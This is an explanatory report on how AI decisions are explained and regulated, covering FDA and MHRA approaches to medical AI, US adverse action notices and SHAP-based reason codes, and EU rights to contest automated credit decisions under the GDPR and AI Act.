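The used-car finding may not apply to medicine, since a specialist may notice errors that a car buyer would miss. But the earlier radiology experiment also found that a format could make wrong suggestions more persuasive, so professional training may not remove the problem. A medical product that combines a scan with a patient's notes could show separate conclusions in the same way, and its developer should test whether doctors trust those conclusions too much when the conclusions agree.

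Lack and colleagues suggest that written reasoning persuades partly because phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the software resemble a person who deliberates. People defer to the software when they also believe that it knows more than they do, since seeming to think is not enough by itself. Decades of claims that AI outperforms doctors have encouraged that belief. Users may then assume that a system that writes well about one case is competent in general.

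Their paper argues for this account but does not test it experimentally. It concludes that people should be discouraged from asking models for reasons. That goes too far, because Mishra and colleagues found a gain in average accuracy, and step-by-step reasoning produced the most accurate diagnoses in the radiology study. A more defensible rule is that developers should not offer a model's written reasons as evidence that clinicians can detect its mistakes.

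### Sources that a clinician can open

Another pair of examples in the FDA's guidance suggests a better use for text. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and give the clinician a prioritised list of approved treatments, one for cancer and the other for depression. Neither decision is urgent, and both programs identify the patient information they use. The guidance classifies the depression program as a device but exempts the cancer program.

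The cancer program identifies the full reports of the studies it relies on and summarises the strength of each, including the number of patients and whether the study was randomised. It shows how it selected the studies and which ones most closely match the patient. It displays the warnings from the drugs' labels. The depression program does not make the full reports available or identify the closest studies.

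An oncologist using the first program can open a study, find that it excluded patients over 75, and reject the recommendation for her 80-year-old patient. Given just a fluent paragraph of reasons, she could check the recommendation only against her own knowledge. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that whether people can verify a claim independently predicts their reliance better than whether they receive an explanation.

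A language model that adds citations to its answer does not necessarily match the cancer program, because it may cite a real study for something the study did not find, or select a study after producing its advice. In a safer design, ordinary software would select the studies by published rules, and the language model would only summarise them. The clinician could then check each summary against the original study, and an auditor could check the selection.

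Readers also have to open the sources. Lack and colleagues cite a figure that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check them. The rate is probably higher for doctors choosing chemotherapy, who have far stronger reasons to check than people searching the web, but a hospital should measure it. It could show doctors 20 recommendations, five of which cite a study that doesn't support them, and record how many studies the doctors open and how many of the five they reject.

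### Testing competence instead

When clinicians cannot check the basis for software's advice, someone has to check how well the software performs. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI (models that produce text, images and other content). The FDA describes it as a request for comments, not as draft guidance or a proposed policy.

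Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the two scales that the FDA paper uses to rate a function's risk. The first is how independently the function acts, from giving information to acting without supervision. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Suggesting a mild steroid cream for a poison ivy rash is low-risk, but advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high-risk, even though the software only provides information.

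Functions for patients may receive a higher rating because patients cannot check the output. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction does not make it less directive. The FDA treats unnecessary escalation as a harm, so software that sends everyone to the emergency department would not count as safe.

The FDA would then assess the device much as medicine assesses clinicians, who show their competence without being examined on every possible case. Developers would first run many benchmark tests outside the clinic, covering up to ten abilities depending on the device. These include recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses and performing consistently for different groups of patients. The tests would apply to the finished product, not just the language model inside it.

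The next stage is clinical confirmation, for which the paper describes five approaches in order of increasing rigour:

1. Run the device on inputs from past patients.
2. Run it during real care, but hide its outputs from the people giving that care.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its outputs on real cases.
5. Conduct a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

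None of the ten benchmark areas covers whether a device's stated reasons match what drove its answer. The approach is close to the position that developers should validate medical AI instead of explaining it. Benchmarking suits a language model better than independent review does, because a test of dosing errors gives the same result whether or not the model's stated reasons are faithful.

Competence tests also have gaps. A public benchmark's questions may have been in a model's training data, so a good score could reflect memorization. The company that supplies the underlying model may also update it without involving the device maker. The FDA is considering repeat tests after such updates. It is also considering a voluntary scheme in which model companies would confidentially give it information such as where their training data came from. That information could help the agency's reviewers,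 but because it would be confidential, it would not give clinicians the description of the data that the January guidance recommends.

The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this trade, arguing that a study before launch covers only one version of a product in one group of patients. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies bring such products to market, so it has an interest in the outcome. Monitoring is necessary for software that changes, but it detects some faults only after patients have encountered them.

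The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's discussion paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices or how much testing each level of risk would require. A developer therefore still has to use the January guidance to decide whether a language model that advises doctors needs FDA review.

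The comment period closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 responses with widely varying advice. Formal policy will take longer. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* quotes the director of the FDA's digital health centre as saying the goal is "formal policy guidance", with both general and narrower documents to follow.

### The UK's recommendations on transparency

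British regulators are also moving towards checking AI products throughout their use. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, set up an independent commission of clinicians, AI experts and regulators in 2025. The commission's report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (MHRA, 2026), came out on 10 September 2026 and makes 44 recommendations.

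For clinicians who use a device, the commission recommends user-centred design and greater transparency, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. It also wants contracts to state what the manufacturer and the hospital must each do to control risks, so that frontline staff do not carry the whole burden. Sharing responsibility is useful because even a doctor who has read everything about a product's validation can be unable to see that its accuracy has fallen across the hospital.

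MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) says that professionals could receive better information and evidence about AI tools, clearer responsibilities and easier ways to report concerns. The FDA similarly asks for a plain account of data and validation, but to help determine whether software is a device, while the British recommendations concern transparency for people who use devices.

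The MHRA's *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report*, from a workshop in its programme for testing new regulatory approaches, describes clarity as especially important in high-pressure settings. It reports that clinicians in intensive care and emergency departments have low confidence in opaque systems, and warns that not understanding a tool may lead to "decision paralysis" or misplaced trust.

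The FDA draws a different conclusion from the same time pressure, since it doubts that a clinician in a hurry can review an explanation at all. Both concerns can be valid. An emergency doctor may need a short display of how reliable an alert is and which readings triggered it, while the model itself has to be fully reviewed before her shift. Low confidence in an opaque system does not show that a longer explanation would improve her decisions.

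Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* reports that, under the commission's recommendations, patients could gain a right to know when AI is involved in their care and to get information about the product. The commission also wants clearer public information about safety concerns. A patient who doesn't know that software contributed to her diagnosis cannot ask how accurate it is for someone like her, or ask a doctor to review the diagnosis.

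Eastern Eye cites a University of Edinburgh study in which patients could be less likely to reveal sensitive information, such as a history of drug use, if they knew that AI was processing the consultation. A doctor with an incomplete history may give worse care. Patients should still be told about the AI, but the notice should explain who will see their information and what the software will do with it.

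The UK government has accepted all 44 recommendations, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). The MHRA has promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by the end of 2026 and will start consulting next year on which products count as AI devices and how to classify them.

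## Refused credit in the United States: stating the true reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses someone credit, or takes other "adverse action" against them, to state its specific reasons, usually in a letter called an adverse action notice. This is a stronger right than the one British patients may gain, which is to know when AI is involved in their care.

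### Who gets a notice and what it must say

A lender takes adverse action when it refuses an application, turns down a request for a higher limit, cancels a credit line or worsens the terms of one customer's account. The Act applies to business loans as well as personal ones. The lender can send its reasons straight away or tell the applicant how to obtain them.

Regulation B, which implements the Act, and its official commentary set out the detailed duties. A creditor's reasons for refusing credit must be specific, must be the principal ones, and must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor".

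The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes a sample form with a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2024) explained why choosing the closest reason on the list is not enough. If a lender considers only references from banks, it should write "insufficient bank references", not the form's "insufficient credit references". If a lender's algorithm rejects someone because of their profession, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believes that profession affects future income. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop would probably have to name the type of shop or goods. In 2008, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had reduced credit limits partly because customers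 used pawn shops and nightclubs.

The notice is meant to expose discrimination, help people correct errors and show them how to improve their credit standing. But the lender doesn't have to reveal its scoring rules, explain why a factor predicts repayment, or say whether the applicant's value for that factor was too high or too low. For example, one of the sample reasons is only "Length of employment".

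A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender uses a credit score from a consumer report. The lender must then disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, normally no more than four. Listing those factors does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because the lender may have refused the application for other reasons.

### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 rule

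The CFPB's two circulars on algorithms and adverse action notices are no longer in force. Circular 2022-03 confirmed that lenders owe applicants specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 added the examples about professions and shops. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew both, along with 65 other documents, from 12 May 2025.

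In the notice, the agency gave general reasons for withdrawing all 67. It wanted to issue guidance only when necessary and when doing so would reduce the burden on companies, and it was cutting back its own enforcement. It did not single out either circular as misreading the law, and it described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

The duty survived, because the circulars had not created it. They were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements, and the words about factors "actually considered or scored" come from the commentary to Regulation B. Lenders have lost the official examples, so a court could decide differently about the applicant's profession. They have also lost the instruction, in a footnote to the 2022 circular, to "validate the accuracy" of post-hoc methods used to produce reasons. A careful lender should do so anyway, since it cannot otherwise know that its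 reasons are accurate.

Regulation B changed in 2026, but its section on adverse action notices did not, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by a consumer law centre that opposes the new rule. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by its audit office, gives 21 July as the date the rule took effect. According to the CFPB's *Regulations and policy*, the rule removes liability for practices that are neutral on their face but disadvantage a protected group, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

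A separate rule of May 2026 removed the reasons for denial from the data that lenders report to the government about small-business loans. That data should not be confused with the letter to the applicant. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade column, describes a new Circular 2026-03 on algorithms. The CFPB does not mention this circular among its recent actions, and the description closely matches the withdrawn circular of 2022, so lenders should not rely on the column without finding the original circular.

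A fair-housing group has asked a federal court to strike down the rule, and the case has a lengthy schedule, according to headlines in Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026). Whatever the court decides, the notice duty stays the same. Its enforcement is less certain, because the CFPB is leaving more enforcement to other federal agencies and the states.

### What the duty requires of an explainer

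The explanation is for one applicant and concerns one decision, so the explainer needs to be faithful to the model for that applicant. A list of the inputs that matter most across all customers is not enough, because it may contain nothing that counted against her.

The explanation also has to use words the applicant understands. Under Markus and colleagues' framework, developers must decide whether a post-hoc explanation needs fidelity or intelligibility more, but a lender needs both. The explanation doesn't have to be complete, since Regulation B discourages giving more than four reasons.

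Lenders usually produce a notice in two steps. An explainer first identifies the inputs that pushed the applicant's score toward refusal. The lender then translates these into standard phrases called reason codes. For example, it might combine counts of mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late into a single reason about late mortgage payments.

A mistake in either step makes the notice inaccurate. In the CFPB's example about professions, a completely faithful explainer could correctly identify the applicant's profession as the reason, but the letter would still be misleading if the lender translated that into "insufficient projected income". Testing the explainer alone would not reveal the lender's mistake.

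### How the Shapley formula divides a score

The game-theory formula behind SHAP, called the Shapley value, divides what a team has earned among its players. Here the inputs are the players, and the amount to divide is the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of a reference group. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every possible set S of the other inputs, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in S. The value v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all the others have values from the reference group. The second bracket is therefore the change in the score when input i also switches to the applicant's value.

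The first bracket is a weight equal to the probability that exactly the inputs in S have switched before i, if the inputs switch one at a time in random order. The weights add up to 1, so the Shapley value is the average effect of switching input i over all possible orders.

Suppose a model subtracts one point only when an applicant has both heavy card debt and a short credit history. The applicant has both, and the reference applicant has neither. If we switch card debt from the reference applicant's value to the applicant's first, the score doesn't change until we also switch credit history, so history gets the whole −1. In the other order, card debt gets it. Averaging the two orders gives each −0.5. This divides the point fairly but doesn't predict the effect of fixing one problem, because fixing either would restore the whole point.

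For a linear score, the order makes no difference. Switching input i always changes the score by the same amount, so the average is simply

φᵢ = weight × (applicant's value − reference value)

where the reference value is the reference group's average for that input. This assumes that the software fills in the missing inputs without regard to correlations between them. Some versions fill them in from people who resemble the applicant on the inputs already switched, and correlated inputs then share the credit even in a linear model.

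In a model with 652 inputs, there are 2⁶⁵¹ possible sets of the other inputs for each input, a number with 196 digits, so software generally has to use shortcuts or approximations.

### One applicant, two main reasons

In this invented example, a lender uses a linear score with two inputs. Each percentage point of credit utilisation, the share of available credit that an applicant is using, lowers the score by 0.03. Each year of credit history raises it by 0.10. The applicant uses 60% of her available credit and has a four-year credit history.

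| | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Contribution | Average of approved applicants | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | 60% | 40% | −0.03 × 20 = −0.6 | 25% | −0.03 × 35 = −1.05 |
| Length of history | 4 years | 12 years | 0.10 × −8 = −0.8 | 12.5 years | 0.10 × −8.5 = −0.85 |

Her main problem is a short credit history when she is compared with all applicants, but high utilisation when she is compared with approved applicants. She and the model are the same in both comparisons. The order changes because approved applicants use much less of their credit than applicants in general, but have only slightly longer histories.

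Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, point out that the commentary to Regulation B lets a lender choose between at least two comparisons. The lender may compare the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average of all applicants. It may also use another method that gives substantially similar results. If the approved applicants in the example only just passed, the commentary names both comparisons in the table.

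The accuracy rule doesn't settle the matter either, because the lender scored both inputs and both lowered her score relative to either group. "Principal" means most important, but an input's importance depends on the comparison. One comparison explains why she scored below the typical applicant, and the other explains why she failed when somebody else passed.

With only two inputs, the notice could list both, so the choice affects only their order. In a model with hundreds of inputs, the choice can determine which four reasons she sees.

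People who narrowly passed are the better reference group for explaining a refusal, because the applicant wants to know what separated her from approval. In this example, the comparison also tends to be more useful to her. Cutting her utilisation from 60% to 25% would raise her score by 1.05, while waiting a year would raise it by only 0.10, so a letter that puts her short history first emphasises the factor she can do least about.

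A lender should choose its comparison group in advance and record the choice. Otherwise it could pick whichever group produced the least awkward reasons and still send accurate letters.

### Testing the tools that lenders can buy

Blattner and Spiess, then both at Stanford, ran the main independent test of these explainers with FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation. The project's funders included JPMorgan Chase. Seven companies that sell explanation software took part in the wider study. For adverse action notices, the researchers compared tools from five of them, along with four open-source versions they set up themselves.

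The study used a national credit bureau's records for more than 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. The models predicted whether someone would default on any card within two years.

| Model | Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees | 652 | 0.871 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |

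The researchers counted applicants as refused if their predicted risk of default was above 10%. They randomly sampled 3,000 of them and asked each company for the four inputs that best explained each refusal.

Nobody knows the true reasons for a decision by a model with 652 inputs, so Blattner and Spiess tested fidelity indirectly. In the first test, they found applicants who were nearly identical to a refused applicant on the four named inputs and checked whether the model accepted them. If it accepted many, the four inputs could not fully explain the refusal. In the second test, they improved the four inputs, within the range found in the data, and counted how many refusals turned into approvals. They also ran both tests on four inputs chosen at random.

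| Explainer | Complex models: similar applicants accepted | Complex models: refusals reversed | Logistic regression: similar applicants accepted | Logistic regression: refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranked by signed value | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Four random inputs | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

A good explainer has a low figure for similar applicants accepted and a high one for refusals reversed. On the complex models, the best versions of SHAP did far better than picking inputs at random, while LIME did barely better. On the logistic regression, LIME did reasonably well and reversed more refusals than SHAP. A lender that had tested LIME on a simple model and then moved to a complex one could therefore have been badly misled.

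Much of the difference between good and bad versions of SHAP came from one setting, which controls how inputs are ranked. The good versions ranked inputs by how much they raised the predicted risk, while others ranked them by the size of their effect, whether it raised or lowered the risk. Suppose the applicant in the earlier example also had a spotless payment record that added 1.2 points to her score. A ranking by size alone would put that record first, and the lender would name a fact in her favour as the main reason for refusing her. On the complex models, the worst version of SHAP let through 24% of similar applicants, compared with 6% for the worst version that used signed values.

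Even the best explainers named inputs that had little effect by themselves. Improving the four inputs an explainer named reversed at most 15% of the refusals by a complex model, yet the model refused almost everyone who resembled the applicant on those inputs. Blattner and Spiess explain that people who are alike on four inputs tend to be alike on many related ones, which stay the same when only the four are improved. Someone with several late mortgage payments, for instance, will have bad values on a whole group of inputs. The four inputs are best read as signs of a broader problem, which is an argument for grouping related inputs before writing the reasons.

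### Do different tools give the same reasons?

Two tools can both score well on fidelity and still give different explanations. Two versions of SHAP that ranked by signed value matched on an average of 2.4 of the four inputs for a refusal by the logistic regression, and 1.8 for a refusal by a complex model. Two versions of LIME matched on 1.1 and 0.3, respectively.

Blattner and Spiess's figures only partly support their claim that most of the disagreement between the good tools disappears when related inputs count as the same. When they sorted inputs into 14 kinds of information, such as credit limits or severe delinquency, agreement on the complex models rose only from 1.8 to 2.25 out of four. Agreement reached 3.1 when they sorted inputs by type of loan, but that scheme has only four categories, so tools will often agree by chance. The 14 kinds are also closer to the reasons that applicants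 read.

An applicant could therefore receive a noticeably different letter if her lender bought different explanation software, even with the same model and decision. Regulation B allows this because it doesn't prescribe a method, but the variation makes the letters less useful for spotting discrimination. If two applicants with similar records get different reasons from different lenders, neither they nor a lawyer can tell whether the lenders' models differ or only their explainers.

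### True reasons and useful advice

Blattner and Spiess also asked six companies for a set of changes that would get each refused applicant approved within 12 months. The law does not require this information. They wanted no more than about four changes per person, and they told the companies which inputs can change in a year and by how much they typically do. The table shows averages across the tools.

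| Model | Changes suggested per applicant | Refusals reversed | Changes larger than any seen in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

The most successful tool for XGBoost reversed 98% of refusals, but it needed an average of 235 changes per person, too many to list in a letter. One tool reversed every refusal by the logistic regression with four changes per person, but more than half of those changes were larger than any the researchers observed over a year.

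Some of these applicants were so far from approval that no advice could have got them approved in 12 months. The researchers also counted each input separately, although paying off one card would improve many of them at once, so the number of real-life steps may be much smaller than 62 or 137. Still, the advice had little in common with the reasons. For refusals by XGBoost, the typical overlap was one input in four, and 37% of applicants had no overlap.

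A lender should not present its reasons for refusing credit as instructions for getting approved. An applicant who is told that high credit utilisation counted against her may pay off her cards and be refused again, even though the first letter was true. Advice on what to change requires a counterfactual, which describes a change that would have led to approval. Counterfactuals have a larger role in the European debate.

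The study provides little evidence about the letters themselves. The credit bureau insisted on hiding the names of some inputs, so nobody could translate the results into reason codes, and no applicant read an explanation. The evaluation shows that some explainers can do the first step of producing a notice reasonably well, but it doesn't show how much accuracy lenders lose in the second step.

### A transparent model for home loans

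A lender could avoid much of the doubt about fidelity by using a model whose reasons anyone can read directly from it. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO and several universities ran the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. FICO released anonymised records of about 10,000 people who had applied for credit secured on their homes. Entrants had to use 23 inputs from credit reports to predict who would fall seriously behind on payments, and to explain the predictions.

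A team from Duke University that included Cynthia Rudin entered a transparent model and won a special award. The model sorts the inputs into ten groups, such as delinquency and utilisation, and calculates a risk score for each. It adds the ten scores using fixed weights and converts the total into a probability. Each group has its own meaning, so it can also serve as a reason for refusing credit.

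Invented figures can show how such a model could produce a notice. An applicant has a delinquency score of 0.8 and a utilisation score of 0.5, and people who narrowly passed average 0.3 on both. If the weights are 1.5 and 2, delinquency adds 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 to her extra risk and utilisation adds 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so delinquency is the first reason. This is the formula for a linear score, and the lender needs no approximation or separate translation from hundreds of inputs.

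Even with a transparent model, the lender must still choose a reference group to compare the applicant with. The two-input score in the earlier example was fully transparent, but the main reason for refusal still depended on that choice. Transparency guarantees that the lender has the right weights and values, but more than one set of reasons can be correct.

Rudin reported that on FICO's data, the best neural networks and the best transparent models differed in accuracy by less than 1%, which fits her general argument against black boxes. The FinRegLab results look less favourable to transparent models, since the logistic regression's AUC was about 0.05 lower than XGBoost's. On a large portfolio, a gap of that size harms both the lender and the people it wrongly refuses.

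But the logistic regression is a weak representative of transparent models. It had 44 inputs against 652, and the researchers were not trying to build the best readable model they could. One company submitted a model with only 20 inputs, designed to be easier to interpret. The published results are anonymous, but the lowest AUC among the six company models was 0.844, so this one was at most 0.027 behind XGBoost. The company did not disclose its method, so outsiders can't judge how readable the model is. Still, the result suggests that a lender can keep most of the accuracy with far fewer inputs.

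The applicant never sees the model, and a faithful explainer could produce the same letter from a black box as from a transparent model. Transparency helps the lender's reviewers more, because they can check every possible reason before the first refusal and remove any input they would be embarrassed to name. If a complex model is clearly more accurate on the lender's own data, a post-hoc explainer can be enough for the notice, provided it ranks contributions by sign, groups related inputs and passes fidelity tests on that model.

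Lenders still need to test the refusal letter on people. A lender could give volunteers an invented credit report with one wrong entry, such as a late payment that never happened, and the letter that results from it. It could then compare how many volunteers find the error when the same reasons are worded differently.

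## Refused credit in Europe: explanations a person can contest

American lenders must tell refused applicants the true reasons for the refusal. In the European Union, an explanation should also enable the person to contest the decision. Article 22 of the main law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with a few exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract. A company that relies on the contract exception must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

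The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, part of the introductory text, but not in Article 22. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Scholars argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until a dispute over a phone contract largely settled the question. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts, sceptics pointed out that recitals are not binding, and Selbst and Powles replied that the rights together required an explanation in practice.

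### A contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the court papers call CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, had run an automated assessment of her and found her creditworthiness insufficient.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what happened next. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more. It had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 a federal court ruled that this was not enough. The ruling became final, but the company disclosed nothing further. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided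 that the company had already met its obligation. CK sued again.

A Vienna court now had to decide exactly what Dun & Bradstreet should hand over, and it appointed an expert. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation.

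There was good reason to check it, because the score Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed showed very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment had treated CK as unable to pay €10 a month.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, how much information is "meaningful" and whether it must be enough to contest the decision and check the explanation's accuracy. It also asked what happens when the information includes trade secrets or other people's data.

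### What the company has to explain

The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22) that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of how the automated process works and of its result. Even if the process is complex, the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of their data were used.

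Handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this duty, because a person could not be expected to follow either. The Court reasoned that the explanation is meant to let a person contest the decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

European law therefore doesn't require a transparent model, but a lender that has one might not satisfy the law just by sending the applicant its points table.

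The words "actually applied" make fidelity a legal requirement. CK seems to have received an account of one calculation while the phone company acted on another, which is a failure of provenance. The Court held that if the two results differed, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference. CK could check the data about herself through the general right of access in Article 15. But the Court did not prescribe a test of fidelity or adopt the expert's list.

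A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not permit this. The procedure suits both audiences well because an authority or court can have an expert examine the formula, while the customer gets an explanation in plain language.

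CK brought her claim against the company that scored her, although it was the phone company that had refused the contract. An earlier ruling about a German credit agency, SCHUFA Holding (C-634/21, 7 December 2023), explains why she could do this. According to Mondaq, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the agency could say that it had only supplied a number, and the lender could say that it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

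### Three rights with different triggers

Two newer laws, the revised Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act (the EU's general law on artificial intelligence), also give people a right to an explanation.

| | GDPR, Article 15 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | The person the data concern | A consumer seeking credit | A person affected by the decision |
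| Who must answer | Whoever controls the processing, including a scoring agency | The lender | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the AI system |
| Trigger | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A significant decision based on a high-risk system's output, which the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
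| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied | The logic and risks of the processing, its significance and its effect on the decision | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Applies from | 2018 | 20 November 2026 | 2 August 2026, most likely |

The directive has the lowest threshold. Suppose a loan officer considers an automated score together with other documents and refuses the loan. The bank could argue that the decision was not solely automated under the GDPR. But *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) points out that the directive requires only that automated processing was involved. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) adds that consumers can also ask for human intervention, give their point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

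Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, which the directive already covers. It could still matter for loans outside the directive and for other high-risk uses, such as recruitment. Annex III of the AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes creditworthiness assessment but not fraud detection.

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act concern a different audience, which in a bank means loan officers and their supervisors. *From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) summarises the two articles. Article 13 requires that people who use a high-risk system be able to interpret its output appropriately, and Article 14 requires human oversight to prevent undue reliance on it. A dashboard of feature attributions might help bank staff, but it gives nothing to the applicant. The experiments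 on clinicians also give reason to doubt that explanations alone would stop a loan officer from accepting a wrong score.

### Did the 2026 amendments defer Article 86?

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Annex III covers creditworthiness assessment, and Articles 13 and 14 are in Section 2, so banks have 16 more months to comply with those articles.

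The right to an explanation under Article 86 has most likely applied since 2 August 2026. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* gives that starting date, though the guide was written before the amendment. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the amendment's new dates concern only the three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment deferred Section 1, which contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. A company could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that Article 86 therefore does not yet apply to any system. An organisation that receives a request for an explanation would be wiser to answer it than to rely on this argument.

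### The smallest change that reverses a refusal

In CK's case, the Court of Justice said that the Vienna court could, for example, find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data "would have led to a different result". A counterfactual explanation gives this kind of information, and a curve showing how her score changes with her income might too. The Court left the decision to the Vienna court, so a lender can't assume that a counterfactual will always be enough.

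Finding a counterfactual is an optimisation problem. If x is the applicant's data, f(x) her score and τ the pass mark, the program looks for altered data x′ that

minimise Σⱼ |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| / sⱼ, subject to f(x′) ≥ τ

The sum measures the distance between the real and the altered data. Each sⱼ is the typical spread of input j among applicants, and dividing by it makes a change in euros comparable with a change in years.

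Take an invented bank whose score is 10 × income + age − 2 × debt, with monthly income and total debt in thousands of euros. The pass mark is 50. An applicant aged 33 earns €2,400 a month and has debts of €6,000, so she scores 24 + 33 − 12 = 45. If the typical spreads are €1,000 for income, 15 years for age and €4,000 for debt, each of these changes would bring her to exactly 50:

| Change | Distance |
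|---|---|
| Five years older | 5 / 15 = 0.33 |
| €500 more income | 500 / 1,000 = 0.50 |
| €300 more income and €1,000 less debt | 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 |
| €2,500 less debt | 2,500 / 4,000 = 0.63 |

According to the program, the bank would have approved her if she were 38. If the developers hold age constant because she can't change it, the result is that the bank would have approved her with €500 more income.

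That answer depends on how the bank measures distance. If the typical spread of incomes were €700, the income change would have a distance of 0.71, and paying off €2,500 of debt would be the smallest change, even with the same applicant and model. All four statements in the table are true, but a letter that contains only one of them suggests there was only one way to pass.

Holding age fixed also hides the age result, which may be the most valuable line in the table for an applicant who wants to contest the refusal. It shows that the bank would have approved someone five years older with the same finances, and Górski notes that a person could use such knowledge in legal proceedings. The Consumer Credit Directive also requires lenders to assess creditworthiness on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's financial and economic circumstances, so the applicant could ask why her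 age counts as such information. A lender should therefore run the search twice, once with every input free to change and once with only those the applicant can influence, and label each set of results.

### A true counterfactual for a mistaken refusal

Suppose the applicant has already repaid half her debt, and the bank's records are out of date. With the correct figure of €3,000 she scores 24 + 33 − 6 = 51, and the bank should have approved her. Given the score the bank calculated, the letter is right that €500 more income would have changed the result, but it does not reveal the mistake. A counterfactual about debt might prompt her to check the figure, but she may not receive one, depending on the measure of distance.

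Counterfactuals first became popular partly because people hoped they would help in such disputes. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) quotes an influential early proposal that counterfactuals could give people more protection than the GDPR envisaged. Selbst and Barocas argued that an explanation helps a person contest a decision when the explanation conflicts with the person's intuitions about how such decisions should work.

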